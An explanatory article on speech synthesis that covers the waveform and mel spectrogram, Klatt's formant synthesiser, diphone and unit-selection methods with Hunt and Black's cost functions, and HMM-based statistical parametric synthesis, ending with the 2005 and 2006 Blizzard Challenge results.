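# Neural text-to-speech: acoustic models, GAN vocoders and voice cloning

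## How speech is represented, and what text-to-speech has to produce

Text-to-speech (TTS), also called speech synthesis, is the artificial production of speech from written text. It reads documents aloud, voices conversational assistants and game characters, and speaks for people who have lost the ability to do so, as it did for the physicist Stephen Hawking (Jurafsky and Martin, *Text-to-Speech*, 2025). Engineers judge a system by its intelligibility, meaning whether a listener can make out the words, and its naturalness, meaning whether the voice sounds like a person talking (Qin and Tan, *TTS Tutorial @ ICASSP 2022*, 2022). According to *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021), neural networks gradually became the dominant method from the 2010s on. Many recent systems also take a recording of somebody's speech, perhaps three seconds long, and read the text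 in that person's voice.

Whatever the method, the output is a long list of numbers.

### The waveform

Sound is a variation in air pressure. A microphone turns the variation into an electrical signal, a converter measures that signal at regular intervals, and the list of measurements is the waveform. Each measurement is called a sample and represents the air pressure at one instant, relative to still air. The sampling rate, or number of samples per second, limits the frequencies that a recording can hold, because a wave needs at least two measurements per cycle, one in its upper half and one in its lower half. A recording at 8,000 samples per second can therefore hold frequencies only up to 4,000 cycles per second, or 4,000 hertz (Hz).

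Telephone speech is traditionally sampled 8,000 times per second, which captures only frequencies below 4,000 Hz. That is enough to understand the speaker. Aalto University's *Waveform*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts the most important information in speech between 300 and 3,500 Hz. But consonants such as "s" carry much of their energy above 4,000 Hz, which is part of why telephone speech sounds dull. A rate of 16,000 samples per second is enough for most purposes, and compact discs use 44,100. Much of the research on neural speech synthesis uses 22,050. At that rate, a ten-second sentence is a list of 220,500 numbers, each usually stored as a 16-bit integer with 65,536 possible values.

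### How a voice makes sound

In English, letters are a poor guide to sounds. The letter "c" stands for one sound in "cougar" and another in "cell". Linguists therefore write pronunciation in phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another in a given language. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one phoneme. The word "speech" has six letters but four phonemes, which a common phonetic alphabet for American English writes as s, p, iy, ch.

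A speaker produces these sounds by pushing air from the lungs between the vocal folds, two small folds of muscle in the larynx. When the folds are close together, the air makes them vibrate and the sound is voiced, as in English vowels and the consonants "b", "v" and "z". When the folds are far apart, they do not vibrate, but the speaker can still make sounds such as "s" and "f" by forcing air through a narrow gap higher up, where turbulence produces a hiss with no regular repetition.

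The fundamental frequency, or F0, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and listeners hear it as pitch. We can calculate it from a waveform by counting how often the wave repeats. In *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use a vowel from a telephone recording as an example. The wave repeats 10 times in 38.75 milliseconds, so F0 is 10 divided by 0.03875 seconds, or 258 Hz.

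The vowel a listener hears depends on the shape of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose), not on F0. The source-filter model treats speech as a source (pulses from the vocal folds, or noise from turbulent air) filtered by the vocal tract. Vocal folds vibrating at 115 Hz also produce weaker waves, called harmonics, at multiples of that rate (230, 345, 460 Hz and so on). Depending on its shape, the vocal tract amplifies some harmonics and damps others, and the frequencies it amplifies most are called formants. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the first two formants are at 268 and 2,416 Hz for the vowel of "tea", 903 and 1,695 Hz for "cat", and 295 and 817 Hz for "moo". Speakers change vowels mainly by moving the tongue and lips, which they can do without changing pitch, and singers can change the note while holding one vowel.

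Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and stress with which words are spoken. It often carries meaning. "You know what I mean" is a statement if F0 falls at the end and a question if it rises. "Content" is a noun with the stress on the first syllable and an adjective with the stress on the second.

### Building a mel spectrogram

Formants and harmonics are hard to see in a raw waveform, and the waveform is hard for a model to predict one sample at a time. Most neural systems therefore use an intermediate representation, the mel spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Computing one takes four steps.

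The program first cuts the waveform into overlapping windows, short enough that the sound hardly changes within each one but long enough to contain a few cycles of the voice. *HiFiSinger* (2020), a paper on synthetic singing, gives the usual rule as two to eight cycles of F0. For a voice at 100 Hz, one cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, so the window should last 20 to 80 milliseconds. The program also fades each window towards zero at both ends, because an abrupt cut creates problems for the next step.

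That step is the Fourier transform, which rewrites the contents of a window as a sum of sine waves. For a window of N samples x[0], …, x[N−1], it computes

X[k] = Σₙ x[n] · e^(−2πi·kn/N), with n running from 0 to N−1.

Each X[k] is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the k-th frequency, and its angle gives the phase, which is where that frequency's sine wave is in its cycle at the start of the window. A spectrogram keeps the magnitudes and discards the phases.

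The third step groups the frequencies into bands that follow human hearing, which distinguishes low frequencies much more finely than high ones. The mel scale expresses this. It converts a frequency f in hertz into

mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700),

so that listeners hear equal distances in mels as roughly equal distances in pitch. Going from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels; going from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz covers about 20. The program lays a row of overlapping triangular filters evenly along this scale and adds up the energy under each triangle, which yields narrow bands at the bottom and wide ones at the top.

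The last step is to take the logarithm, because the ear's response to loudness is also roughly logarithmic. Silence would be a problem, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Chunked Autoregressive GAN for Conditional Waveform Synthesis* (2021) uses a typical solution, raising any value below 0.00001 to 0.00001 before taking the base-10 logarithm.

*iSTFTNet* (2022) uses a very common setting on LJSpeech, a public set of 13,100 clips, about 24 hours in all, of one woman's speech. The sampling rate is 22,050 samples per second. Each window, or frame, covers 1,024 samples (46 milliseconds) and starts 256 samples (12 milliseconds) after the one before, an interval called the hop. There are 80 mel bands, so each frame has 80 values. At about 86 frames per second (22,050 / 256), one second of speech becomes about 6,890 numbers, a little under a third of the 22,050 in the waveform.

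A mel spectrogram loses fine frequency detail and phase. If 80 bands cover the range up to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring bands are about 25 Hz apart near the bottom of the range and about 175 Hz apart around 5,000 Hz, so the harmonics of a 115 Hz voice are distinct at the low end and blurred together at the high end. Phase affects the shape of the waveform. If two sine waves are added together, shifting one by a fraction of a cycle changes the shape of their sum but not the strength of either component. Many different waveforms can therefore have the same mel spectrogram. To turn it back into sound, an estimation algorithm or a trained network has to supply phases that agree from one overlapping window to the next.

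### Text analysis, acoustic features, waveform

Tan and colleagues divide a modern system into three components. Text analysis turns written characters into linguistic features, of which phonemes are the most important. The acoustic model turns these into acoustic features, such as a mel spectrogram, and the vocoder turns those into a waveform. The term "vocoder" is older than neural speech synthesis. King (2011) explains in *An introduction to statistical parametric speech synthesis* that a vocoder originally converted speech into a compact set of parameters for transmission and rebuilt it at the other end. A synthesiser needs only the rebuilding half when it generates speech.

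The chain is a useful way to compare methods that otherwise have little in common, since they differ mostly in what they put into each slot, or in which slots they merge. It also shows how much material a system has to add. Suppose a speaker takes half a second over the word "speech":

| Representation | Size for "speech" |
|---|---|
| Characters | 6 letters |
| Phonemes | 4 |
| Mel spectrogram | about 43 frames of 80 values, roughly 3,400 numbers |
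| Waveform | 11,025 numbers |

Text analysis first has to write out in words anything that people do not pronounce as written. Tan and colleagues give the example of the year "1989", which has to become "nineteen eighty nine"; the same digits before the word "dollars" would need a different expansion. Early systems did this with hand-written rules, and later ones used neural networks or a mixture of the two. Text analysis also has to determine pronunciation, which can be ambiguous from spelling alone. Qin and Tan use the question "Do you live near a zoo with live animals?", in which "live" has a different vowel each time and only the grammar shows which one to use. Neural acoustic models have taken over much of the remaining linguistic analysis, and some accept plain letters, but even those need numbers to be expanded before they can handle ordinary text.

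### One sentence, countless correct recordings

The table understates the difficulty because the text doesn't contain the missing information. King uses the vowel in "speech" to show what affects a sound. The "p" before it shifts the formants, and the word's having only one syllable affects the vowel's length. A typical system of the time also considered the stress of the neighbouring syllables, the position of the word in its phrase and the length of the whole utterance. In principle, the speaker's mood and the identity of the listener matter too, but most systems left them out. An actor who reads the same line twice will produce two different but correct waveforms.

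Researchers call this the one-to-many problem, and it affects how one can train a model. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, and a loss is a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. Training adjusts those values in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss on a set of examples.

The obvious loss, the squared difference between the network's output and a real recording, leads the network to average the different ways a sentence can be read. Suppose the training data contain a sentence twice, once with the pitch rising at the end and once with it falling. If nothing in the input distinguishes the two, the network gets its lowest loss by predicting a flat ending that neither reading had.

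The problem is much worse for waveforms. Two recordings of a steady tone that differ only by half a cycle sound the same, but their average is silence. Qin and Tan place the one-to-many problem in both of the later stages, because the acoustic model has to choose durations, pitch and loudness, and the vocoder has to choose phase. They add that simple difference losses can work on mel spectrograms but cannot be applied directly to waveforms, and that more advanced generative models therefore developed faster for vocoders than for acoustic models. This is a good reason to use a mel spectrogram as an intermediate step. It discards phase, so the acoustic model doesn't have to make a choice that simple losses handle very badly, and the choice is left to the vocoder, which is built to make it.

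### Measuring the result

With many correct answers, closeness to one particular recording is a weak test of quality, so the field relies on listeners. In the standard test, people hear a sample and rate it, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Papers usually print it with a 95% confidence interval, as in 4.10 ± 0.08. In its simplest form the half-width of the interval is

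1.96 · s / √n,

where n is the number of ratings and s their standard deviation. With 400 ratings and a standard deviation of 0.8 this comes to 0.08. If one repeated the test many times with fresh ratings, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the average that an unlimited number of ratings would give. The formula assumes independent ratings and covers only sampling error, so it does not make scores from two different tests comparable.

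A paired comparison is easier for listeners, who hear the same sentence from two systems and choose the better one. The experimenter counts the choices over, say, 50 sentences in random order. In the graded version, comparative MOS (CMOS), listeners give a score from −3 (much worse than the reference) to 3 (much better). An average of zero means that listeners had no overall preference, which makes CMOS a natural way to compare a synthetic voice with a human recording.

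Jurafsky and Martin hold that human listeners remain the best judges and treat automatic scores as a supplement. Two such scores matter for neural TTS. Word error rate measures intelligibility: a speech recogniser transcribes the synthetic audio, and a program compares the transcript with the text that the system was supposed to speak. If S words are wrong, D are missing and I are extra, and the text has N words, then

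word error rate = 100 · (S + D + I) / N.

A recogniser that transcribes "the train leaves at nine" as "the train leaves at night" has made one error in five words, an error rate of 20%. Recognisers also make mistakes on clear human speech, so the error rate is most informative when compared with the rate for real recordings of the same sentences.

The other score, speaker similarity, measures whether a synthetic voice matches the person it is meant to copy. It borrows from speaker verification, the technology that checks whether a caller is who they claim to be. A network converts each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents whose voice it is, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists a and b:

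similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A value of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction, and lower values mean the network places the voices further apart. Different verification networks arrange voices differently, so a similarity of 0.6 from one cannot be compared with 0.7 from another.

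## Hand-written rules and joined recordings

Until the 1990s, researchers usually made computers speak by writing rules for each sound by hand. According to *Fundamentals and recent advances in HMM-based speech synthesis* (Tokuda and Zen, 2009), the field moved to large collections of recorded speech in the 1990s. Recordings made synthetic voices more natural, but each new voice required hours of one person's speech.

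### Formant synthesis

A formant synthesiser turns the source-filter model into a program. Klatt (1980), in *Software for a cascade/parallel formant synthesizer*, published the code for one that ran at 10,000 samples per second. For voiced sounds it produces regular pulses, so an F0 of 200 Hz means a pulse every 50 samples. For sounds such as "s" it produces random noise. The pulses or noise then pass through resonators, which are small filters that each strengthen the frequencies around one formant. If x[n] is the n-th sample going into a resonator, the sample coming out is

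y[n] = A · x[n] + B · y[n−1] + C · y[n−2].

Two settings, the formant's frequency F and its bandwidth W, fix the three constants. With T as the time between samples,

C = −e^(−2πWT), B = 2e^(−πWT) · cos(2πFT), A = 1 − B − C.

A formant at 1,000 Hz with a bandwidth of 50 Hz gives A = 0.376, B = 1.593 and C = −0.969. Each output sample depends heavily on the previous two, so a single pulse makes the resonator produce a fading tone at about 1,000 Hz. For vowels, Klatt fed the output of each resonator into the next, which gives the formants the right relative strengths automatically. Sounds such as "s" needed resonators side by side, each with its own volume control.

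Klatt's program had 39 control parameters. Matching an arbitrary English sentence could mean varying 20 of them, with new values every 5 milliseconds, or up to 4,000 numbers per second. Klatt wrote it for experiments on speech perception, in which a researcher could set the values by hand, but a text-to-speech system had to get them from rules. The International Speech Communication Association's page *Classic Speech Synthesis* describes tables specifying how the parameters should change over time for each speech sound. The tables and rules did the job of an acoustic model, and the synthesiser that of a vocoder.

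According to ISCA, Klatt's synthesiser became Stephen Hawking's voice and the basis of the original DECtalk, a commercial product from the computer maker Digital. *DECtalk Software* (Hallahan, 1995) lists telephone services and access to information for visually impaired people among DECtalk's uses.

The speech was intelligible because the rules covered the main features that distinguish sounds, such as formant frequencies, their movement between sounds, and whether the source was voicing or noise. It sounded artificial because human speech also contains much variation that nobody had written rules for. The source was also crude, because the gap between Klatt's pulses had to be a whole number of samples. The pitch could be 200 Hz (50 samples) or 204 Hz (49 samples), but not between them. Klatt warned that a slow glide might sound like "a sort of staircase of mechanical sounds", but he didn't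 think the effect was bad enough to justify a higher sampling rate.

In a listening experiment described on the Acoustical Society of America's press site, people found DECtalk much harder to understand than any of the voices built from joined recordings.

### Diphone synthesis

Concatenative synthesis joins recordings, so it doesn't need rules to describe each sound. Diphone synthesis, one form of it, stores units that run from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next. It cuts there because the spectrum is steadier than at the edges of a phoneme, where the sound changes fastest. Each diphone therefore contains the whole transition between two sounds. "Cats" needs five: silence to "k", "k" to "a", "a" to "t", "t" to "s", and "s" to silence. A language with 40 phonemes has at most 1,600 such pairs, not counting silence, which is few enough for a speaker to record them all. Acoustics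 Today's *Klatt's 'History of speech synthesis' Archive Part C* includes a recording of Joe Olive's diphone synthesis from 1977.

The system stores one copy of each diphone, with one pitch and one duration, and has to alter it to suit the sentence. A common method cuts the recording into overlapping windows, each spanning two cycles of the voice. Placing the windows closer together raises the pitch, and repeating some lengthens the sound. But the more a program alters a recording, the worse it tends to sound. *Multisyn* (Clark, Richmond and King, 2007) describes unit selection as an attempt to avoid this problem. The database holds many copies of each unit, spoken in different contexts, and the program looks for copies that already have roughly the right pitch and length, which it can ideally use unaltered.

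### Hunt and Black's two costs

*Unit Selection in a Concatenative Speech Synthesis System* (Hunt and Black, 1996) gives the standard formulation of unit selection. The system it describes, CHATR, uses whole phonemes as units. It first turns the text into a list of targets, one per phoneme, each with a desired pitch, duration and loudness. It then finds a recorded unit for each target.

The target cost measures how badly a recorded unit u fits its target t. It is a weighted sum of 20 to 30 differences:

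T(t, u) = Σⱼ wⱼ · Tⱼ(t, u).

Some of the differences are numerical, such as the gap between the desired and recorded pitch. Others concern the neighbouring sounds. For example, the difference is 1 if the target "a" should follow a voiced consonant but the recorded "a" followed an unvoiced one, and 0 if the two consonants match in voicing.

The concatenation cost, or join cost, measures how badly two units fit together. It is also a weighted sum:

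J(u, u′) = Σₖ vₖ · Jₖ(u, u′).

Hunt and Black based the join cost on three differences measured at the join: pitch, loudness (as log power), and cepstral distance, which compares the overall shapes of the two spectra. If two units were next to each other in the original recording, their join cost is zero because there is no join to hear. The program therefore tends to reuse whole stretches of natural speech without anyone having to define longer units.

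For n targets, the program chooses the units that minimise

Σᵢ T(tᵢ, uᵢ) + Σᵢ J(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ),

where the first sum covers all n units and the second covers the n − 1 joins. Hunt and Black also add a cost for joining the first and last units to silence, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose a system needs an "s" followed by an "a", and the database has two copies of each. The target costs are 0.2 for s1, 0.5 for s2, 0.6 for a1 and 0.3 for a2. The speaker recorded s1 and a1 together, so their join cost is 0.

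| Path | Target costs | Join cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a1 | 0.2 + 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| s1, a2 | 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| s2, a1 | 0.5 + 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| s2, a2 | 0.5 + 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The best path is s1 followed by a1, with the lowest total, 0.8, although a2 matches its target better than a1 does. Picking the best match for each target separately would give s1 and a2, whose total is 1.2 because they join badly.

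### Searching the database

A real sentence has too many paths to list. Ten targets with 1,000 candidates each have 10³⁰ paths. The Viterbi algorithm can find the lowest-cost path without listing them all because each join cost depends only on the two units being joined. It moves through the sentence from left to right and, for each candidate, keeps only the lowest-cost path to it.

In the example, the path to a1 has a cost of 0.2 through s1 (0.2 plus a join cost of zero) and 0.9 through s2, so the algorithm keeps s1. The path to a2 has a cost of 0.9 through s1 and 0.8 through s2, so it keeps s2. With the target costs of a1 and a2 added, the two remaining paths have total costs of 0.8 and 1.1. The two discarded paths can't be part of the best answer, whatever sound comes next. For the ten-target sentence, this reduces the number of join costs to compute to nine million.

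That was still too many for the computers of 1996, so Hunt and Black pruned the candidates. Their program first kept units whose neighbouring sounds resembled the target's, then narrowed these by target cost and finally by concatenation cost. Keeping 20 candidates per target would cut nine million joins to 3,600. With 10 to 20 candidates, the search ran in near real time on a database of about 100,000 units, and faster than real time on databases under 50,000. Pruning can discard the best path, but Hunt and Black found it had little effect on speech quality. Their databases, in Japanese and English, held between 10 and 150 minutes of speech.

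### Setting the weights

The weights determine how the program trades closeness to the target against smoothness of the joins when no candidate is perfect. If every join cost in the example fell to 40% of its value, s1 followed by a2 would have the lowest total cost, 0.78. The "a" would then be closer to its target, but the join would be rougher.

Hunt and Black tried two ways of learning the weights from natural speech. Both use cepstral distance to approximate how different two sounds seem to a listener.

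Weight space search finds the weights by trial and error. The experimenters hold some real sentences out of the database and use the exact pitch, timing and loudness of each as the target. The program synthesises each sentence with a given set of weights and measures how far the result is from the real recording. Hunt and Black tested three to five values for each weight, in all combinations, on at least ten sentences. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of weights. Even after Hunt and Black split the search into several passes, training took more than 150 hours for about an hour of recorded speech.

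Regression training does not require synthesising any speech. It takes each recorded unit in turn as the target and finds the 20 other recordings of the same phoneme that sound closest to it. For each of these, it measures the acoustic distance and the individual differences that make up the target cost. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the distance from those differences. Training took between 1 and 10 hours and could give separate weights to different classes of phoneme, but it covered only the target cost. For joins, Hunt and Black took the weights for spectrum and loudness from an earlier listening experiment on joined Japanese speech and set the weight for pitch by hand.

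Hunt and Black reported that both methods consistently produced better speech than hand-tuned weights, but they gave no scores. Listeners only slightly preferred regression. Hunt and Black had expected a larger gain and had no clear explanation. Clark and colleagues later doubted that training the weights was worth the effort. They set theirs by intuition, giving the most weight to a unit's position in the phrase and then to stress, and found that a well-designed database could produce intelligible speech with no target cost. Their early listening results suggested that few audible joins mattered more than fine distinctions between bad candidates.

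### Rare contexts and a fixed style

A cost function can only choose among the recordings in the database. Clark and colleagues' target cost considers, among other things, three positions in the phrase, five parts of speech, four positions in the syllable and four in the word. With two levels of stress, that makes 480 contexts for each diphone, or 768,000 for 1,600 diphones. Many of these combinations never occur in English, but their largest voice contained only 175,000 speech sounds. Each rare combination is unlikely, but there are so many that an ordinary sentence has a fair chance of containing at least one. The program then has to use a unit from the wrong context, or one that joins badly. *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* (Zen, Tokuda and Black, 2009), a review of the main rival method, points out that a single bad join can spoil a whole utterance for the listener.

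When a diphone is missing from the recordings, such as the "a" to "t" in "cats", Clark and colleagues' system can extend the units on either side and join them at the boundary between the two sounds, or substitute a similar diphone.

Leaving joins between consecutively recorded units unpenalized can also cause mistakes. A phrase usually sounds very unnatural if its last diphone comes from the middle of a recorded phrase. Clark and colleagues tried a heavy penalty for this, but it did not work well. If the diphone came at the end of a long stretch of continuous recording, the join penalties avoided along that stretch could outweigh the penalty for the diphone.

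More data helps, as four of their voices show. (A phone here is one spoken instance of a speech sound.)

| Voice | Recorded speech | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fsew0 | 14,000 phones, about 30 minutes | Unnatural and often hard to understand |
| awb | 36,000 phones, 1.4 hours | Mostly reasonable, with frequent lapses in intelligibility |
| jon | 60,000 phones | Excellent on bathroom design, its intended subject; worse than awb on anything else |
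| nina | 175,000 phones | Clearly better than awb, but poor at questions, lists and dates |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The speaker for fsew0 had measuring instruments in her mouth, and the speaker for jon talked fast, which disrupted the automatic labelling. Still, Clark and colleagues consider the 1.4 hours of awb the minimum for reasonable performance.

A more fundamental weakness of nina is its script, which came entirely from newspapers. Newspapers contain few questions, so the database had hardly any examples of a voice rising at the end of a sentence. Unit selection barely alters its recordings, so it can't produce a way of speaking that the speaker never recorded. Cheerful and apologetic voices would each need their own recordings, and Zen and colleagues describe recording such variety as very difficult and costly.

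### What a new voice required

Commercial developers recorded far more than 1.4 hours. In 2017, Apple said a voice for its assistant Siri required 10 to 20 hours of speech recorded in a professional studio. Siri by then used a neural network to help select recordings, but it still joined them together. The blog post *Deep Learning and Siri's voice* reproduces a passage in which Apple gives a minimum of 15 hours, which software cut into one to two million half-phones. The speech company CereProc puts the typical requirement at 30 hours in *Voice Demo*, though that page advertises its newer neural system. Another blog post, *Voice Cloning* (2010), gives 10 to 40 hours of studio readings for a custom voice from AT&T.

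These hours are slow to collect. Microsoft tells customers who are recording custom neural voices that most voice actors can record for only two or three hours a day, and recommends recording three or four days a week. At that pace, 20 hours takes roughly two to three weeks and 40 hours three to seven, even if every take is usable. The speaker also has to sound the same throughout. Zen and colleagues report that changes in the speaker's voice over time became a serious problem once databases reached tens of hours.

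The New York Times article *Software Is Called Capable of Copying Any Human Voice* (2001) reported AT&T's claim that its Natural Voices software could recreate particular voices, including those of long-dead celebrities, but also noted some robotic tones and unnatural inflections. One of the ready-made voices, Mike, read out driving directions and e-mail, according to Discover's *The Mathematics of ... Artificial Speech*. The Acoustical Society of America's page describes software that let people with fluent speech make a personal voice from a few hours of recordings at home.

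Copying a voice was much harder without the speaker's help. A willing speaker could return to the studio to record any missing sounds. Speech recorded for other purposes often contains noise, varies with the microphone and room, and lacks some of the necessary sounds. Zen and colleagues expected these problems to make the synthetic voice considerably worse.

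## Statistical parametric synthesis

Unit selection plays back parts of a speaker's recordings, whereas statistical parametric synthesis keeps only statistics of the recordings, such as the average spectrum of an "a" in a certain kind of context, and generates new speech from those. Zen and colleagues describe the output as, roughly, the average of a set of similar-sounding speech segments. This method avoids bad joins between recorded segments, and its voices take up little space. An hour of 16-bit speech at 16,000 samples per second fills about 115 megabytes, while the voices in Toda, Nakamura and Tokuda (2007), *Details of Nitech HMM-Based Speech Synthesis System for the Blizzard Challenge 2005*, took up less than 2 megabytes each. A desktop computer of the time generated speech with them about three times faster than real time.

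Most systems of this kind used hidden Markov models (HMMs), which speech recognition researchers had already developed. *Speech Synthesis Based on Hidden Markov Models* (Tokuda, Nankaku and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 76% of the speech synthesis papers at a major 2012 conference used HMMs.

### States, contexts and decision trees

Training begins by converting the recordings into parameters from which a vocoder can rebuild the sound. An analysis program divides the speech into frames, often spaced 5 milliseconds apart, and describes the shape of each frame's spectrum with about 20 to 50 numbers. For the source, it records whether the frame is voiced and, if so, its F0. STRAIGHT, the most widely used vocoder for this kind of synthesis, adds a measure of how noisy the voice is in each frequency band. WORLD, a later vocoder, uses the same three kinds of information.

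An HMM represents a phoneme as a series of states, usually three or five, in a fixed order. Each state covers a run of frames and has a mean and a variance for every parameter. Roughly, the first state of an "a" describes how the vowel begins and the last describes how it ends. The states are "hidden" because nothing in a recording marks where one ends and the next begins. The training algorithm alternates between estimating which frames belong to which state and updating the means and variances to make the recordings more probable.

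A vowel sounds different in different contexts, so the system ideally needs a separate model for each context. The English recipe for HTS, the standard free toolkit, defines context by the two phonemes on each side, along with stress, phrasing and many other features. With 40 phonemes, there are 40⁵, or about 102 million, possible sequences of five, and almost none of them will occur in the recordings.

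Decision trees let contexts share data. A tree starts with every version of a state in one group and splits the group with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the preceding sound is voiced or whether silence follows. It stops when another split would improve the fit too little to justify the extra parameters. Contexts in the same final group, or leaf, share one mean and variance. The program can also find a leaf for a context that the speaker never recorded, because it can answer the questions from the text alone. Spectrum, F0 and duration have separate trees because the spectrum depends mainly on the phonemes, while pitch and timing also depend on stress and phrasing.

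Duration needs its own model. In a plain HMM, a state has a fixed probability a of continuing for another frame, so the probability that it lasts d frames is

P(d) = a^(d−1) · (1 − a).

In a standard hidden Markov model, the most probable duration of every state is a single frame. Synthesis systems instead give each state a normal distribution of durations and use its mean. To speak a sentence, the program finds the decision-tree leaf for each state of each phoneme, puts the states in order, sets their durations, generates the parameters and sends them to the vocoder.

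### From stepped means to a smooth trajectory

The simplest way to generate a parameter is to choose its most probable value in every frame. For a normal distribution this is the mean, which stays constant for as long as the state lasts. The parameter therefore changes only between states, and listeners can hear the jumps.

Dynamic features, or deltas, remove the steps. During training, the model also learns the mean and variance of the change from one frame to the next. During synthesis, the program looks for the whole sequence of values c₁, c₂, … that best fits both kinds of statistics. With normal distributions, the most probable sequence is the one that minimises

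Σₜ (cₜ − μₜ)² / σₜ² + Σₜ (cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − δₜ)² / sₜ²,

where μₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the value itself, and δₜ and sₜ² are those of the change.

Suppose two states last two frames each, so that the means are 0, 0, 1, 1. The mean change is 0 and all the variances are 1. The first frame has no predecessor, which leaves three changes, and the program has to minimise

c₁² + c₂² + (c₃ − 1)² + (c₄ − 1)² + (c₂ − c₁)² + (c₃ − c₂)² + (c₄ − c₃)².

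Setting the derivative with respect to each value to zero gives four equations:

2c₁ − c₂ = 0
−c₁ + 3c₂ − c₃ = 0
−c₂ + 3c₃ − c₄ = 1
−c₃ + 2c₄ = 1

The solution is the smooth sequence 1/7, 2/7, 5/7, 6/7, which has a total of 3/7. The stepped sequence fits the means perfectly, but its jump gives it a total of 1. Each equation involves only neighbouring frames, so computing time grows in proportion to the length of the sentence.

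The smooth sequence also has a smaller range, 5/7 instead of 1, and the variance of its four values drops from 0.25 to about 0.09. This is a small example of oversmoothing. In a real system the means have already lost detail, because each is an average over many recorded frames. Oversmoothing a spectrum flattens the formant peaks and makes the speech sound muffled.

### Why the speech sounded buzzy and muffled

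Zen and colleagues attribute the poor sound quality to the vocoder, the accuracy of the acoustic model and oversmoothing.

Early HMM systems sounded buzzy because their vocoders drove the filters with either regular pulses or noise, much as Klatt's synthesiser did for most sounds. A real voice often contains both at once. STRAIGHT mixes pulses and noise in proportions that vary by frequency band, which reduces the buzz.

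The HMM was inaccurate because it wrongly assumes that the statistics of speech stay constant within a state and that, given the state, each frame is independent of its neighbours. Standard training also treats acoustic features and their changes between frames as unrelated, although the two depend on each other in synthesis. Researchers got significantly better speech by training the model to generate trajectories that matched the recorded ones.

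Many papers blamed oversmoothing for the shortcomings of HMM synthesis, but Merritt and King knew of no formal study that supported the claim when they wrote *Investigating the shortcomings of HMM synthesis* (2013). They analysed recorded speech with STRAIGHT, altered the spectral parameters in controlled ways, and resynthesised the speech. They smoothed the parameters over time by two amounts or not at all, and multiplied their standard deviation by 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.4. Thirty listeners each heard 140 pairs of sentences and judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same quality. Smoothing over time made little difference, but listeners easily heard incorrect variance and could tell too much from too little.

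A follow-up by Merritt, Latorre and King, *Attributing Modelling Errors in HMM Synthesis*, added a full HMM system and a "pseudo-HMM". The pseudo-HMM started from a real recording of the test sentence and replaced the frames in each state with their median, so it averaged within one example of a sound but never across contexts. Every version kept the pitch and timing of the original recording. Forty-five listeners compared 22 versions, and the pseudo-HMM came out much closer than the full HMM to speech that had only passed through the vocoder.

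Merritt and colleagues concluded that, once the variance is about right, averaging across contexts is the biggest cause of lost naturalness. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the full HMM also had to predict how noisy the source was. But if they are right, the main cause is the same sharing of data that lets the system speak sentences it has no examples of.

The two experiments gave different results for heavy smoothing. In the first, a window of 110 frames did little harm, but in the second, a window of 21 frames made the speech sound far from natural. This may be because they used different speakers and methods of spectral analysis. In both experiments, light smoothing was harmless and the correct variance was important.

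This fits the success of a remedy called global variance. The system measures how much each parameter varies over every training sentence and learns the distribution of those variances. It then generates the trajectory c that maximises

w · log P(c) + log P(v(c)),

where P(c) is the HMM's probability for the trajectory, v(c) is the trajectory's variance, and w balances the two terms. A trajectory that is too flat scores badly on the second term. A cruder method is to stretch the values around their average. In the example above, multiplying the distances from 0.5 by 1.7 gives about −0.11, 0.14, 0.86 and 1.11, which brings the variance back to 0.25. Merritt and colleagues cite earlier work in which such stretching helped as much as the full method. Neither can recover details that averaging has removed, and Zen and colleagues note that global variance introduced some artificial sounds of its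 own.

### The Blizzard Challenges of 2005 and 2006

Research groups used to test their systems on their own recordings, so a good score could reflect a good speaker rather than a good system. Black and Tokuda describe an evaluation in which everyone used the same data in *The Blizzard Challenge*. In 2005, six teams built voices from about 1,200 recorded sentences by each of four speakers. They received the recordings of two speakers in advance and the other two sets with the test sentences. They then had one week, later extended to two, to synthesise 250 sentences in each voice. Speech experts, volunteers and American undergraduates rated some of the synthesised sentences from 1 to 5 and typed what they heard in others. Some of the sentences they typed were nonsense, such as "The unsure steaks overcame the zippy rudder", so that listeners couldn't use the meaning to guess the words.

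Accounts of the outcome conflict. Zen and colleagues write that in both 2005 and 2006 listeners preferred one of the statistical systems and understood it better. *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (King, 2014) reports that the most natural-sounding system in every challenge joined recordings, while statistical systems were easier to understand. The organisers identified teams only by letter, so the published scores cannot show which account is correct.

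The 2006 results do show how close it was. Bennett and Black (2006), in *The Blizzard Challenge 2006*, report on 14 teams, who used about 5,000 sentences by one American man and, in all but one case, also built a voice from a smaller subset. These are the mean opinion scores of two leading teams and of the man's real recordings:

| Listeners | C, full data | K, full data | Real speech | C, subset | K, subset | Real speech |
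|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.32 | 3.70 | 4.66 | 3.25 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| Volunteers | 3.51 | 3.46 | 4.51 | 3.64 | 3.25 | 4.62 |
| Under-25s | 3.73 | 3.74 | 4.44 | 3.79 | 3.27 | 4.79 |

On the subset, Team C had the highest ratings and the fewest word errors in all three groups. On the full data, Team K had the highest ratings from two groups and Team C from the third. Both accounts could be partly right about 2006 if C was statistical and K joined recordings, but that is a guess.

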